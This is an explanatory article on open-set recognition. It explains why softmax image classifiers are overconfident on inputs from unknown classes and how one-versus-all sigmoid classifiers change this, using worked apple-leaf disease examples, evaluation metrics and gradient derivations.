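# One-versus-all classifiers as a remedy for softmax overconfidence in open-set recognition

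## What is open-set recognition, and what is a one-versus-all classifier?

Open-set recognition is the task of correctly classifying inputs that belong to a class in the training data and rejecting those that do not. A one-versus-all classifier is one tool for this task. It consists of one yes-or-no classifier per class, and all of them can return a no for the same input.

An apple orchard gives a simple case. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained image classifiers on photographs of apple leaves, each with one of five labels: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot or healthy. A standard classifier of this kind has five possible outputs. If someone points the camera at a flower, the output is still one of the five leaf labels, possibly with a high probability next to it. (Flowers were the most leaf-like of the three kinds of foreign image in Shah's tests.)

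The five leaf labels are the known classes, meaning classes with labelled examples in the training data. K is the number of known classes, here 5. The flower is an unknown input, meaning a test input that belongs to no known class. An unknown input may look ordinary to a person.

A standard classifier assumes a closed world, in which every test input belongs to a known class. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) explains that if only K classes exist, the decision boundaries divide the whole input space into K regions. Every possible image then falls into one of them, including images that belong to none of the K classes. Almost all tests of computer-vision systems used only known classes in 2013, when *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues) gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem. That definition includes the risk of accepting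 inputs from open space, the region far from all training data.

In practice, an open-set system needs a score for each known class and a number, s(x), that is large when the input x is probably unknown. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is to return the class with the highest score if s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Two neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is very close to open-set recognition. Both separate inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, but open-set recognition also includes assigning known inputs to the right class, which the usual OOD evaluation scores ignore. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists further differences, mostly of habit. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and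 using the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers train on one dataset and take the unknowns from others. They also often add outside data to the training, which open-set work discourages. Yang and colleagues still conclude that both fields mostly aim to detect new classes.

Authors draw the line between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give two examples for a classifier of dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is still a dog but looks different from the training pictures, which is covariate shift. A fox belongs to a new class, which is semantic shift. An open-set system should label the first "dog" and reject the second. It is less clear whether an OOD detector should flag the dog in the raincoat. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set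 Recognition*, take OOD detection to cover every kind of shift, while Yang and colleagues take it to be mainly the detection of new classes. This disagreement may matter less than it seems for judging methods. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested leading methods in both settings and found that their results in the two were strongly correlated.

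In ambiguity rejection, the input belongs to a known class, but it is unclear which one. For example, an early lesion on a leaf could be scab or frog-eye leaf spot, and the photograph does not settle which. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish this from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity can persist however much data one collects, because the classes overlap in the measured features or because the chosen type of model cannot express the true boundary.

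The theory of rejecting ambiguous inputs goes back to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that the best policy is to reject an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. His result assumes that the probabilities are correct and that every input belongs to a known class. An input from an unknown class breaks the second assumption, and nothing guarantees that its highest probability will be low. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, states that "uncertain is not unknown", and that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to a learning system at all.

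### From features to probabilities

A neural network classifier first turns the input x into a list of numbers, the features f(x). Its last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The weights w_k and the offset b_k belong to class k, and training sets their values. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further function has to turn it into a probability. Softmax does this for all K logits together:

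p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The sigmoid function does it for one logit, without reference to the others:

q_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and −1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which sum to one apart from rounding. The sigmoids are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1.88. They don't have to sum to one, because each is the probability of a yes to a separate question.

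Each function comes with its own training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For softmax it is normally cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the true class. For sigmoids it is binary cross-entropy, one term per class. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, write the sum as

−log q_y − Σ log(1 − q_k), with the sum over every class k other than y.

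If the first class is the true one in the example, the cross-entropy is 0.35. The binary losses sum to 0.13 + 1.31 + 0.31 = 1.75, mostly because the second class has a sigmoid output of 0.73 when its target is 0. Softmax training can leave a wrong class with a high logit as long as the right class has a higher one, whereas sigmoid training penalises the wrong class's high logit in either case.

### One choice among K, or K separate choices

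A network with softmax outputs chooses among all K classes at once. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020), in *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification*, call this an all-versus-all (AVA) classifier. In older literature, such as Rifkin's (2006) lecture notes *Multiclass Classification*, "all-vs-all" instead means a separate classifier for every pair of classes, a scheme better known as one-versus-one.

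A one-versus-all (OVA) classifier, also called one-versus-rest, consists of K binary classifiers, each of which separates one class from the others. It needs no new data. To train the scab classifier, one relabels every scab image "yes" and every other image "no". Then one goes back to the original labels and does the same for rust, and so on, K times in all. The 8,527 images in Shah's main training set would give these five sets of labels:

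| Question | Images labelled yes | Images labelled no |
|---|---|---|
| Scab? | 2,626 | 5,901 |
| Healthy? | 2,515 | 6,012 |
| Frog-eye leaf spot? | 1,731 | 6,796 |
| Rust? | 1,011 | 7,516 |
| Powdery mildew? | 644 | 7,883 |

With five classes, each training image is labelled yes for one classifier and no for the other four. The K classifiers can be K separate networks or K sigmoid outputs on one shared network, and the labels are the same either way. At test time, the simplest rule picks the class with the highest probability of a yes and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold.

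The right-hand column contains only apple leaves, so no flower appears as a negative example. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, argue that unknown inputs are implicit in the negative side of each binary classifier, so a well-designed OVA classifier should reject them without having seen any. Dhifli and Diallo (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, consider the same construction biased, because the set of things that are not scab is unlimited and the training negatives are a narrow, unrepresentative part of it. Both descriptions are accurate. How well a classifier that learned to reject rusty leaves also rejects flowers depends on the features and the form of the logits, not just on the relabelling.

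### How the method went out of use and came back

OVA is much older than its use against unknown inputs. The support vector machine (SVM), a leading classifier of the early 2000s, separates two classes with a boundary, so people with more than two classes had to combine binary classifiers, and OVA was the obvious way to do it. Rifkin remarks in his notes that OVA is so simple that many people invented it independently, and that it is hard to write papers about.

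OVA still had a poor reputation. Allwein, Schapire and Singer compared five ways of combining SVMs and found OVA clearly the worst. On the satimage dataset, its error rate was 40.9%, against 13.3% for the best scheme. Rifkin reran the comparison with a different type of SVM and got 7.9% for OVA, with all five schemes between 7.9% and 8.2%. Rifkin had tuned a parameter on the test data, which makes the rerun less reliable, but the 27-point gap disappeared, probably because the binary classifiers in the first comparison were badly tuned.

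Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that OVA is as accurate as any other approach, provided that the underlying binary classifiers are well tuned. Rifkin's notes give results from their experiments on ten datasets, with parameters chosen by cross-validation on held-out parts of the training data. OVA was better than one-versus-one on two datasets, worse on three, and not clearly different on five. The largest gap in favor of one-versus-one was on a dataset with 48 classes and about 11 examples of each, where OVA had an error rate of 53.7% and one-versus-one 42.8%. These results loosely support the claim, with exceptions on some hard problems.

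That dispute was about accuracy on known classes, and nobody in it was trying to reject inputs. Lee, Lin and Wahba objected that, given enough data, every SVM in an OVA scheme answers no wherever no class has a probability above one half, so the scheme cannot identify the most likely class. Rifkin replied that this matters only on very hard problems and goes away with a squared loss. In open-set recognition, an all-no answer is desirable for an unknown input. But an ambiguous input from a known class can also produce one, so an all-no answer does not prove that the input is unknown.

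Deep learning removed the original reason for OVA, since one network can produce K logits at once, and softmax became the default. Franchi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that deep learning had mostly discarded OVA in favour of AVA, but researchers had already begun returning to it. In 2017, Shu and colleagues built DOC, a text classifier with one sigmoid output per class, to reject documents on unknown topics. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) still names DOC as a representative deep open-set method. In 2020, Padhy and colleagues and Franchi and colleagues both used OVA to get better uncertainty estimates. OVA now also serves as a simple baseline for models that keep updating on new data after training, as in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, where Li (2026) replaced softmax with sigmoid outputs.

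### Four ways to measure success

Suppose a classifier has two known classes, scab and rust, and is tested on images of four leaves and four flowers. The confidences below are invented, and each is the highest class probability for one image.

| Image | Highest-scoring class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scab leaf | scab | 0.95 |
| Scab leaf | scab | 0.85 |
| Rust leaf | rust | 0.75 |
| Rust leaf | scab (wrong) | 0.55 |
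| Flower | rust | 0.80 |
| Flower | scab | 0.60 |
| Flower | scab | 0.40 |
| Flower | rust | 0.20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. There are 16 pairs of one leaf and one flower, and the leaf has the higher confidence in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. AUROC requires no threshold and ignores the class label, so the two pairs in which the misclassified rust leaf outscores a flower still count in full.

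FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. With only four leaves, reaching 95% means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The system also accepts two of the four flowers at that threshold, so the FPR95 is 0.5. This metric depends on a threshold, but the 95% requirement determines it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and researchers often compute it on known inputs alone. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With five equal-width bins, the four leaves give an ECE of 0.25. With two, they all fall into the upper bin, where the average confidence is 0.775 and the accuracy is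 0.75, so the ECE drops to 0.025. Four images are far too few for a real test, but ECE also depends on the choice of bins in larger tests, although it needs no rejection threshold. Padhy and colleagues used 15 bins.

Macro-F1 evaluates the system's final decisions, including rejections. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of inputs given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the fraction of inputs in the class that get the label). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes, including "unknown", so a rare class counts as much as a common one. At a threshold of 0.5, the F1 scores for scab, rust and unknown are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.67, and macro-F1 is 0.61. At a threshold of 0.7, the system also rejects the misclassified rust leaf and one more flower, and macro-F1 rises to 0.75, while the other three metrics do not change. Two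 papers can therefore report different macro-F1 scores for the same trained network just because they use different thresholds.

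## Why is a softmax classifier confident about inputs from no known class?

Padhy and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to two properties of the standard classifier, and fixing one does not fix the other. The first is that softmax normalisation leaves no probability for "none of these classes". The second is that the linear logits do not measure how far the input lies from the training data.

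### Softmax depends only on differences between logits

A network with three known classes, scab, rust and powdery mildew, might produce the logits (−2, −6, −7) for one image and (3, −1, −2) for another. Considered individually, the first image's logits give no evidence for any class, while the second image's give fairly strong evidence for scab. Sigmoids would turn the two scab logits into 0.12 and 0.95, but softmax gives scab a probability of 0.976 for both images.

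The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), above and below the fraction line, so it cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_k) / (exp(c) · Σ exp(z_j)) = p_k

Softmax depends only on the differences between an input's logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can be different for every input. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) includes a formal proof. If the top class leads the other two by 4 and 5, its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−4) + exp(−5)), or about 0.976.

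Normalisation guarantees only that the top class gets a probability of at least 1/K, which is 0.2 with five classes. A flower with five equal logits would get exactly that, but to get high confidence it only has to resemble one class somewhat more than the others. Shah describes this as a zero-sum competition, in which high confidence in one class necessarily suppresses the rest, and this can inflate the confidence on unknown inputs.

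### What training does to the overall level

Cross-entropy training does nothing to make the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes, lower for unknown inputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, where the target t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each sum to one, so the K gradients sum to zero, and training pushes the true class's logit up by the same total amount as it pushes the others down. For the logits (2, 1, −1) with the first class true, the gradients are −0.2946, 0.2595 and 0.0351.

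The same holds for the weights of the final layer. With a learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent on one image changes the weight vector of class k as follows:

w_k ← w_k − η (p_k − t_k) f(x)

The change sums to zero over the K classes, so the sum of the weight vectors, S = w_1 + … + w_K, keeps its random starting value throughout training, whatever the data. The sum of the offsets b_k also stays constant. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from the shift invariance of softmax. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) adds that, in the limit of very small steps, the entries of S are the only independent quantities that a softmax classification layer conserves. A fixed sum of weights does not by itself fix the sum of the logits. That sum is fixed in the simpler model of *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*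 (2026), where the logits are trained directly.

Weight decay changes this by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The gradient never pushes S back up, so S shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Kunin and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 on the 200-class dataset Tiny ImageNet and found that the formula matched the results almost perfectly. With their learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 and 100 passes over the 100,000 training images, the formula predicts that S ends at 68% of its starting value for λ = 0.0001 and 14% for λ = 0.0005.

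This argument requires that the loss depend on the logits only through softmax and that the final layer be linear, with a separate weight vector for each class. It still holds with momentum, which only combines past gradients that each sum to zero. It does not hold for the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer sum to zero even though the gradients do.

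When the conditions hold and S has shrunk to zero, the average logit is the same for every input. If the offsets also sum to zero, the logits sum to zero too, so the highest one cannot be negative. Such a network can produce (3, −1, −2) but never (−2, −6, −7). It therefore cannot give an unknown input low logits for every class, which would be the natural sign that the input is unknown, and replacing softmax with another function after training does not change this. If S has not shrunk, the average logit varies between inputs, but the variation depends on the random starting weights and the loss never corrects it.

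### Far from the data, one logit outgrows the rest

The shape of the logits causes a different problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of some class if one moves far enough from the data in almost any direction. The family consists of networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. The proof has four steps:

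1. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, every layer only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, v_k · x + a_k.
2. There are finitely many such patterns. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, each convex, with its own v_k and a_k.
3. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight ray from the origin. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, so after finitely many crossings the ray stays in one region for good.
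4. In that last region, logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k, a straight line in α. The class with the steepest slope eventually leads, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to one.

If the slopes are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 and the constants are zero, the top probability rises from 0.43 at α = 1 to 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50, even though the input has not become any more like scab.

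The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical v_k in any region, which is very likely in a trained network. Ties for the steepest slope then occur in only a negligible set of directions. The theorem covers networks with convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU units, and max and average pooling. It doesn't cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't help, because the largest logit's lead still grows without limit.

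Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues took random noise images and looked for the smallest scaling factor α at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved those values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95% on each of four datasets. Training the network to also give low confidence on and around noise images raised the CIFAR-10 median to 45.3, so high confidence required more scaling but was still possible.

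Softmax does not always give confident predictions far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from these points every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

### How much of this matters for ordinary images?

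In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax confidence separates known from unknown inputs considerably better than chance on standard image tests, and they investigate why. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from a decade of papers that softmax outputs do not measure a model's lack of knowledge, but if these statements were strictly true, softmax confidence would do no better than chance.

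Their explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and an unrelated image contains few of these patterns, or contains them in unusual combinations. The feature vector of a flower therefore tends to be shorter than that of a leaf, whereas scaling up an input makes its feature vector longer. Halving the feature vector of the image with leads of 4 and 5, ignoring the offsets, reduces the leads to 2 and 2.5 and the confidence from 0.976 to 0.82.

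Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much different causes contribute to softmax's failures. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unknowns. A score based on softmax entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, had a mean AUROC of 0.884. Replacing it with an estimate of how common the input's features were in training raised the mean to 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point gain to softmax's high confidence on unusual features and low confidence on ambiguous known inputs. They attribute the 7.4 points still separating this from a perfect score to feature overlap, where known and unknown inputs have nearly the same features.

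The split depends on how good the feature estimate was, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even so, runaway logits do not seem to be the main reason classifiers accept ordinary unknown images. Feature overlap cannot be repaired by changing the output layer, but better features can reduce it. In networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the overlap almost disappeared, although the unknowns in those tests were easy, such as satellite images shown to a pet classifier.

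### Low confidence has two possible meanings

Suppose a leaf with an early lesion, which could be scab or rust, has logits (3, 3, −6), and a flower has logits (0.5, 0, −0.5). The top softmax probability is 0.50 for the leaf and 0.51 for the flower. The leaf strongly resembles two known classes and the flower resembles none, but any threshold on this probability that rejects the flower also rejects the leaf.

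Softmax confidence is low near the boundaries between known classes, so an unknown input gets low confidence only if its features fall near one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows this on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where softmax entropy was high only along the boundary between them. In its tests on images, the softmax entropies of unknown inputs overlapped strongly with those of ambiguous inputs from known classes.

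Larger datasets have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, compared ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had accepted more than one label with photographs of classes outside the training set. The AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only about 0.6. The opposite error also occurred when pictures of striped textures, an unknown class, got confidences just like those of known images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) reports that the problem gets worse with hundreds of classes, because many of them look alike and softmax spreads the probability of a familiar object over several similar labels.

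### Scores from before the normalisation

The usual baseline score for detecting unknown inputs is the maximum softmax probability, max p_k. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed replacing it with the maximum logit, max z_k, and Vaze and colleagues did the same for open-set recognition. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits:

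E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy is lower for inputs that look known, so the negative energy, −E(x), is easier to compare with the other two scores. It is a smoothed version of the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K. None of these scores requires retraining. For the invented logits used so far, they are:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
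|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scab leaf | (3, −1, −2) | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| Scab or rust | (3, 3, −6) | 0.50 | 3 | 3.69 |
| Flower | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.18 |

The maximum logit and the energy both group the ambiguous leaf with the known inputs and score the flower much lower. They do so even though each set of logits sums to zero, so the overall level carries no information. With a zero sum, the maximum logit equals the top class's average lead over all K classes, counting its lead over itself as zero. For the ambiguous leaf, that is the average of 0, 0 and 9. The maximum softmax probability depends mostly on the lead over the second-highest class, so one other class with a similar logit is enough to lower it.

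*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that the maximum logit ignores the other classes. The formula does use only the largest logit, but if the logits sum to zero, that logit equals minus the sum of the others, so the other classes still affect the score.

Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both quantities tend to be higher for inputs from known classes, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful difference. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network assigned a softmax confidence of 1.0 to an image from a known class and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

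Training with cross-entropy cannot, by itself, make energy track the density of the training data, although they describe the two as theoretically aligned. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits lowers the energy by c(x) but leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. *TriScore* (2026) points out a more practical flaw. Some classes tend to have higher logits than others on known inputs, whatever the image shows, so it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

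Neither the maximum logit nor the negative energy solves the problem of inputs far from the data. If the logits of a ReLU network sum to zero, their slopes along a ray also sum to zero, so the largest slope is positive. Both scores therefore grow without limit along the ray, and the softmax confidence rises with them.

Changing the output function also does not remove overlap between the features of known and unknown classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. Even a score based on distances between features, without a softmax, had an AUROC of only 0.537. The features determine the logits, so no output function could have done much better on that network.

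## What changes when each class gets its own yes-or-no output?

With a separate sigmoid for each class, the outputs depend on the logits themselves and not only on the differences between them. The two images from the earlier example have logits (−2, −6, −7) and (3, −1, −2) for scab, rust and powdery mildew. Softmax gives scab the same probability for both, but a threshold of 0.5 on the highest sigmoid output rejects the first and accepts the second.

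| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (−2, −6, −7) | (3, −1, −2) |
| Softmax probability of scab | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Sigmoid outputs | 0.119, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.953, 0.269, 0.119 |
| Sum of the sigmoid outputs | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| Cross-entropy if the label is scab | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| OVA loss if the label is scab | 2.13 | 0.49 |

The gain comes from giving each class its own output, not from using a sigmoid. With only two classes, scab and rust, the softmax probability of scab is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))), which is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so a low probability of scab means a high probability of rust. Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, distinguish this from using two sigmoids, which measure each class's score separately and can both be low.

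### The loss and its gradients

The OVA loss adds up the binary cross-entropies of the K outputs: L = −log q_y − Σ log(1 − q_k), where y is the true class and k runs over the other classes. It is small only if the true class's output is close to 1 and every other output is close to 0. Suppose both images are scab leaves from the training set. The softmax cross-entropy is 0.025 for each, so softmax training has almost nothing left to correct. The OVA loss is 2.13 for the first image, almost entirely because the scab output is too low. For the second image it is 0.49, and most of that comes from the rust output of 0.269.

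Each term of the loss contains one logit, so the gradients are easy to derive. The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q). For the true class, the derivative of −log q_y is therefore −q_y(1 − q_y) / q_y, or q_y − 1. For any other class, the derivative of −log(1 − q_k) is q_k(1 − q_k) / (1 − q_k), or q_k. With a target t_k of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, one formula covers both cases:

∂L/∂z_k = q_k − t_k

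The gradient q_k − t_k has the same form as the softmax gradient, p_k − t_k, but q_k does not depend on the other logits. The gradients are −0.881, 0.002 and 0.001 for the first image, and −0.047, 0.269 and 0.119 for the second. With softmax, they are −0.024, 0.018 and 0.007 for both images.

Softmax training therefore pushes the scab logit up equally hard whether it is −2 or 3. Li, Xiao and Shen argue that this makes it hard to give all images of a class a uniformly high score, whereas the OVA loss pushes hardest on the lowest scores. Jang and Kim (2021), in *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, point out that once the true class is well ahead, softmax gradients for the other classes almost vanish, even if those logits have not fallen much, so the network learns little about what makes an image a non-match. In the example, the OVA loss pushes the rust logit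 of −1 down with a gradient of 0.269, compared with only 0.018 for softmax.

### Where the outputs have to sum to one

The targets sum to one, so the OVA gradients sum to q_1 + … + q_K − 1, which is zero only when the outputs sum to one. A training step raises the sum of the logits if the outputs sum to less than one and lowers it if they sum to more. One step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the logits, moves the sum of the outputs from 0.12 to 0.25 for the first image and from 1.34 to 1.28 for the second.

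The gradient for the offset b_k is the average of q_k over the training images minus the share of those images that belong to class k. When training has converged, and if there is no weight decay on the offsets, this gradient is zero. In Shah's training set, 30.8% of the images show scab, so the scab output must average 0.308. The shares of the five classes add up to one, so the five outputs must add up to exactly one on average over the training set, though their sum can differ from one on individual images.

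A flower's softmax outputs must sum to one, but its five sigmoid outputs can sum to anything between 0 and 5. One-versus-all training allows the flower's total to be low but does not push it down, because the training data contains no flowers.

Softmax gradients sum to zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can break this on a computer. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard code rounds the true class's gradient to zero when its logit is far above the others. The other classes still have small gradients, so the sum is no longer zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) describes how the same error moves the average class weight vector, which would otherwise stay fixed. Rounding can therefore shift the overall level of the logits, but there is no reason for it to lower that level for unknown inputs.

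### Why the sigmoids have to be part of training

Replacing softmax with sigmoids in an already trained classifier may not be enough to reject unknown inputs. If softmax training has left logits that sum to zero, the highest logit is never below zero, so its sigmoid is never below 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing. For example, the flower with logits (0.5, 0, −0.5) gets 0.62 for scab and is accepted.

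A threshold of 0.8 would reject that flower and still accept a leaf with a top logit of 3. But because the sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, the highest sigmoid output ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does and has the same AUROC. Sigmoids added after training only rescale the maximum logit to a number between 0 and 1, which looks like the probability of a yes even though the network wasn't trained to output one.

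The logits of a softmax classifier don't have to sum to zero, and when they don't, the result can be even more arbitrary. Li, Xiao and Shen trained ResNet-18 networks on the ten MNIST digits, with average starting offsets between 0 and −10 in the notation used here. Without weight decay on the offsets, softmax training barely changed them. Before the offset was added, the true class scored about 5.64 and each wrong class about −0.63. These scores give the true class a softmax probability of 0.98, regardless of the shared offset.

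The outputs of sigmoids applied to the same scores would depend entirely on the offset. With an offset of 0, the true class gets 0.996, but each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.35, so the ten outputs sum to 4.1. With an offset of −10, the true class gets 0.013, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every ordinary digit. The networks trained with the OVA loss always ended with an offset that put the yes-or-no boundary between the scores of the right and wrong classes, whatever offset they started with.

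Li, Xiao and Shen prove that softmax and OVA training lead to the same geometry under idealised conditions: equally many images per class, weight decay, and features that training can set freely. In both cases the class weight vectors have equal length, are evenly spread and sum to zero. The sum of the logits is therefore the same for every input, known or unknown, even under OVA. The two methods differ in the offset of the logits, which the OVA loss determines and the softmax loss does not.

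In an invented example with three classes, a scab leaf scores 6 for scab and −3 for each of the other classes before the offsets are added. Softmax training with weight decay on the offsets leaves them at 0. Training with the OVA loss and without that decay sets them to about −1.85, where the leaf's three outputs (0.984, 0.008 and 0.008) sum to one. Pearce and colleagues found that unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, so the table shows what happens when the scab leaf's feature vector shrinks.

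| Feature length, relative to the scab leaf | Softmax probability of scab | Scab sigmoid added after softmax training | Scab sigmoid after OVA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 0.978 | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| 0.25 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.413 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.136 |

After OVA training, every class's output defaults to no for an input with none of the learned patterns. With the same weights but an offset of 0, each output would be 0.5, which favors neither yes nor no. Half-length features still produce a yes in the last column, so the default only helps with inputs that activate the features weakly.

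Evidence from larger networks also suggests that OVA training puts scores for different images on a common scale, which a fixed threshold requires. Li, Xiao and Shen took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 30 more passes with each loss. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 76.7% with softmax and 77.1% with sigmoids. They also used a stricter measure, which counts an image as correct only if the true class scores above a single threshold shared by all images and every other class scores below it. On this measure, accuracy was 34.5% with softmax and 66.9% with sigmoids. All the test images came from known classes, so these results support the claim about a common scale but do not test the claim about unknown inputs.

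Retraining the whole network may not be necessary. Li and Shelhamer, in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, put sigmoids on a CIFAR-10 network trained with softmax and retrained only the final layer, which kept accuracy at 93.9%. On corrupted images, with house numbers as the unknowns, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.806. With the more similar images of CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, it rose only from 0.776 to 0.784. When sigmoids replaced softmax without any retraining, accuracy fell to 89.3%. This drop is odd, because a sigmoid does not change which logit is highest, so it is weak evidence for retraining. The arguments about the offset and the threshold are better reasons to retrain.

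### Why every class should return a no

The case for using OVA against unknown inputs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each binary classifier learns to return a no for inputs unlike its class.
2. An unknown input is unlike every known class.
3. Therefore every classifier returns a no, and the system rejects the input.

Jang and Kim (2021) argue in *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* that each sigmoid output learns to separate matching examples from dissimilar ones, so each can independently reject an unknown input. But the system rejects the input only if all K outputs do. If each of 100 classifiers wrongly accepted 1% of unknown inputs, and the errors were independent, the system would accept 63% of them. The figure would be lower if the classifiers tended to fail on the same inputs, but small error rates per class can still add up.

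In the premise about learning, the phrase "inputs unlike its class" is too broad. Training teaches the scab classifier to answer no only for the other four kinds of leaf, which Zhang and colleagues describe as playing the part of outliers. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) goes further and states that the one-versus-rest layer gives a reasonable representation of all other classes, including those absent from training. The method depends on this generalisation, but the loss does not guarantee it. If dark spots are enough to tell scab from the other leaves, nothing in training penalises a yes for any image with dark spots, such as a speckled petal.

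The boundary's position depends on the known classes. For each training image, *OVANet* (2021), a method for adapting classifiers to new kinds of images, updates the classifiers for the true class and the hardest negative class, so that the boundary reflects the smallest distance between classes. The distance from scab to its nearest known neighbour then determines how far from scab an input must be to get a no. This is a sensible guess about unknown classes, but the boundary could be too loose if the known classes are far apart.

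Shu and colleagues note that training pushes the positive examples of a class well above a logit of zero, but the default boundary stays at zero, where the output is 0.5. An unknown document can easily fall in the gap between them, like the input with half-length features in the table. They therefore use thresholds higher than 0.5.

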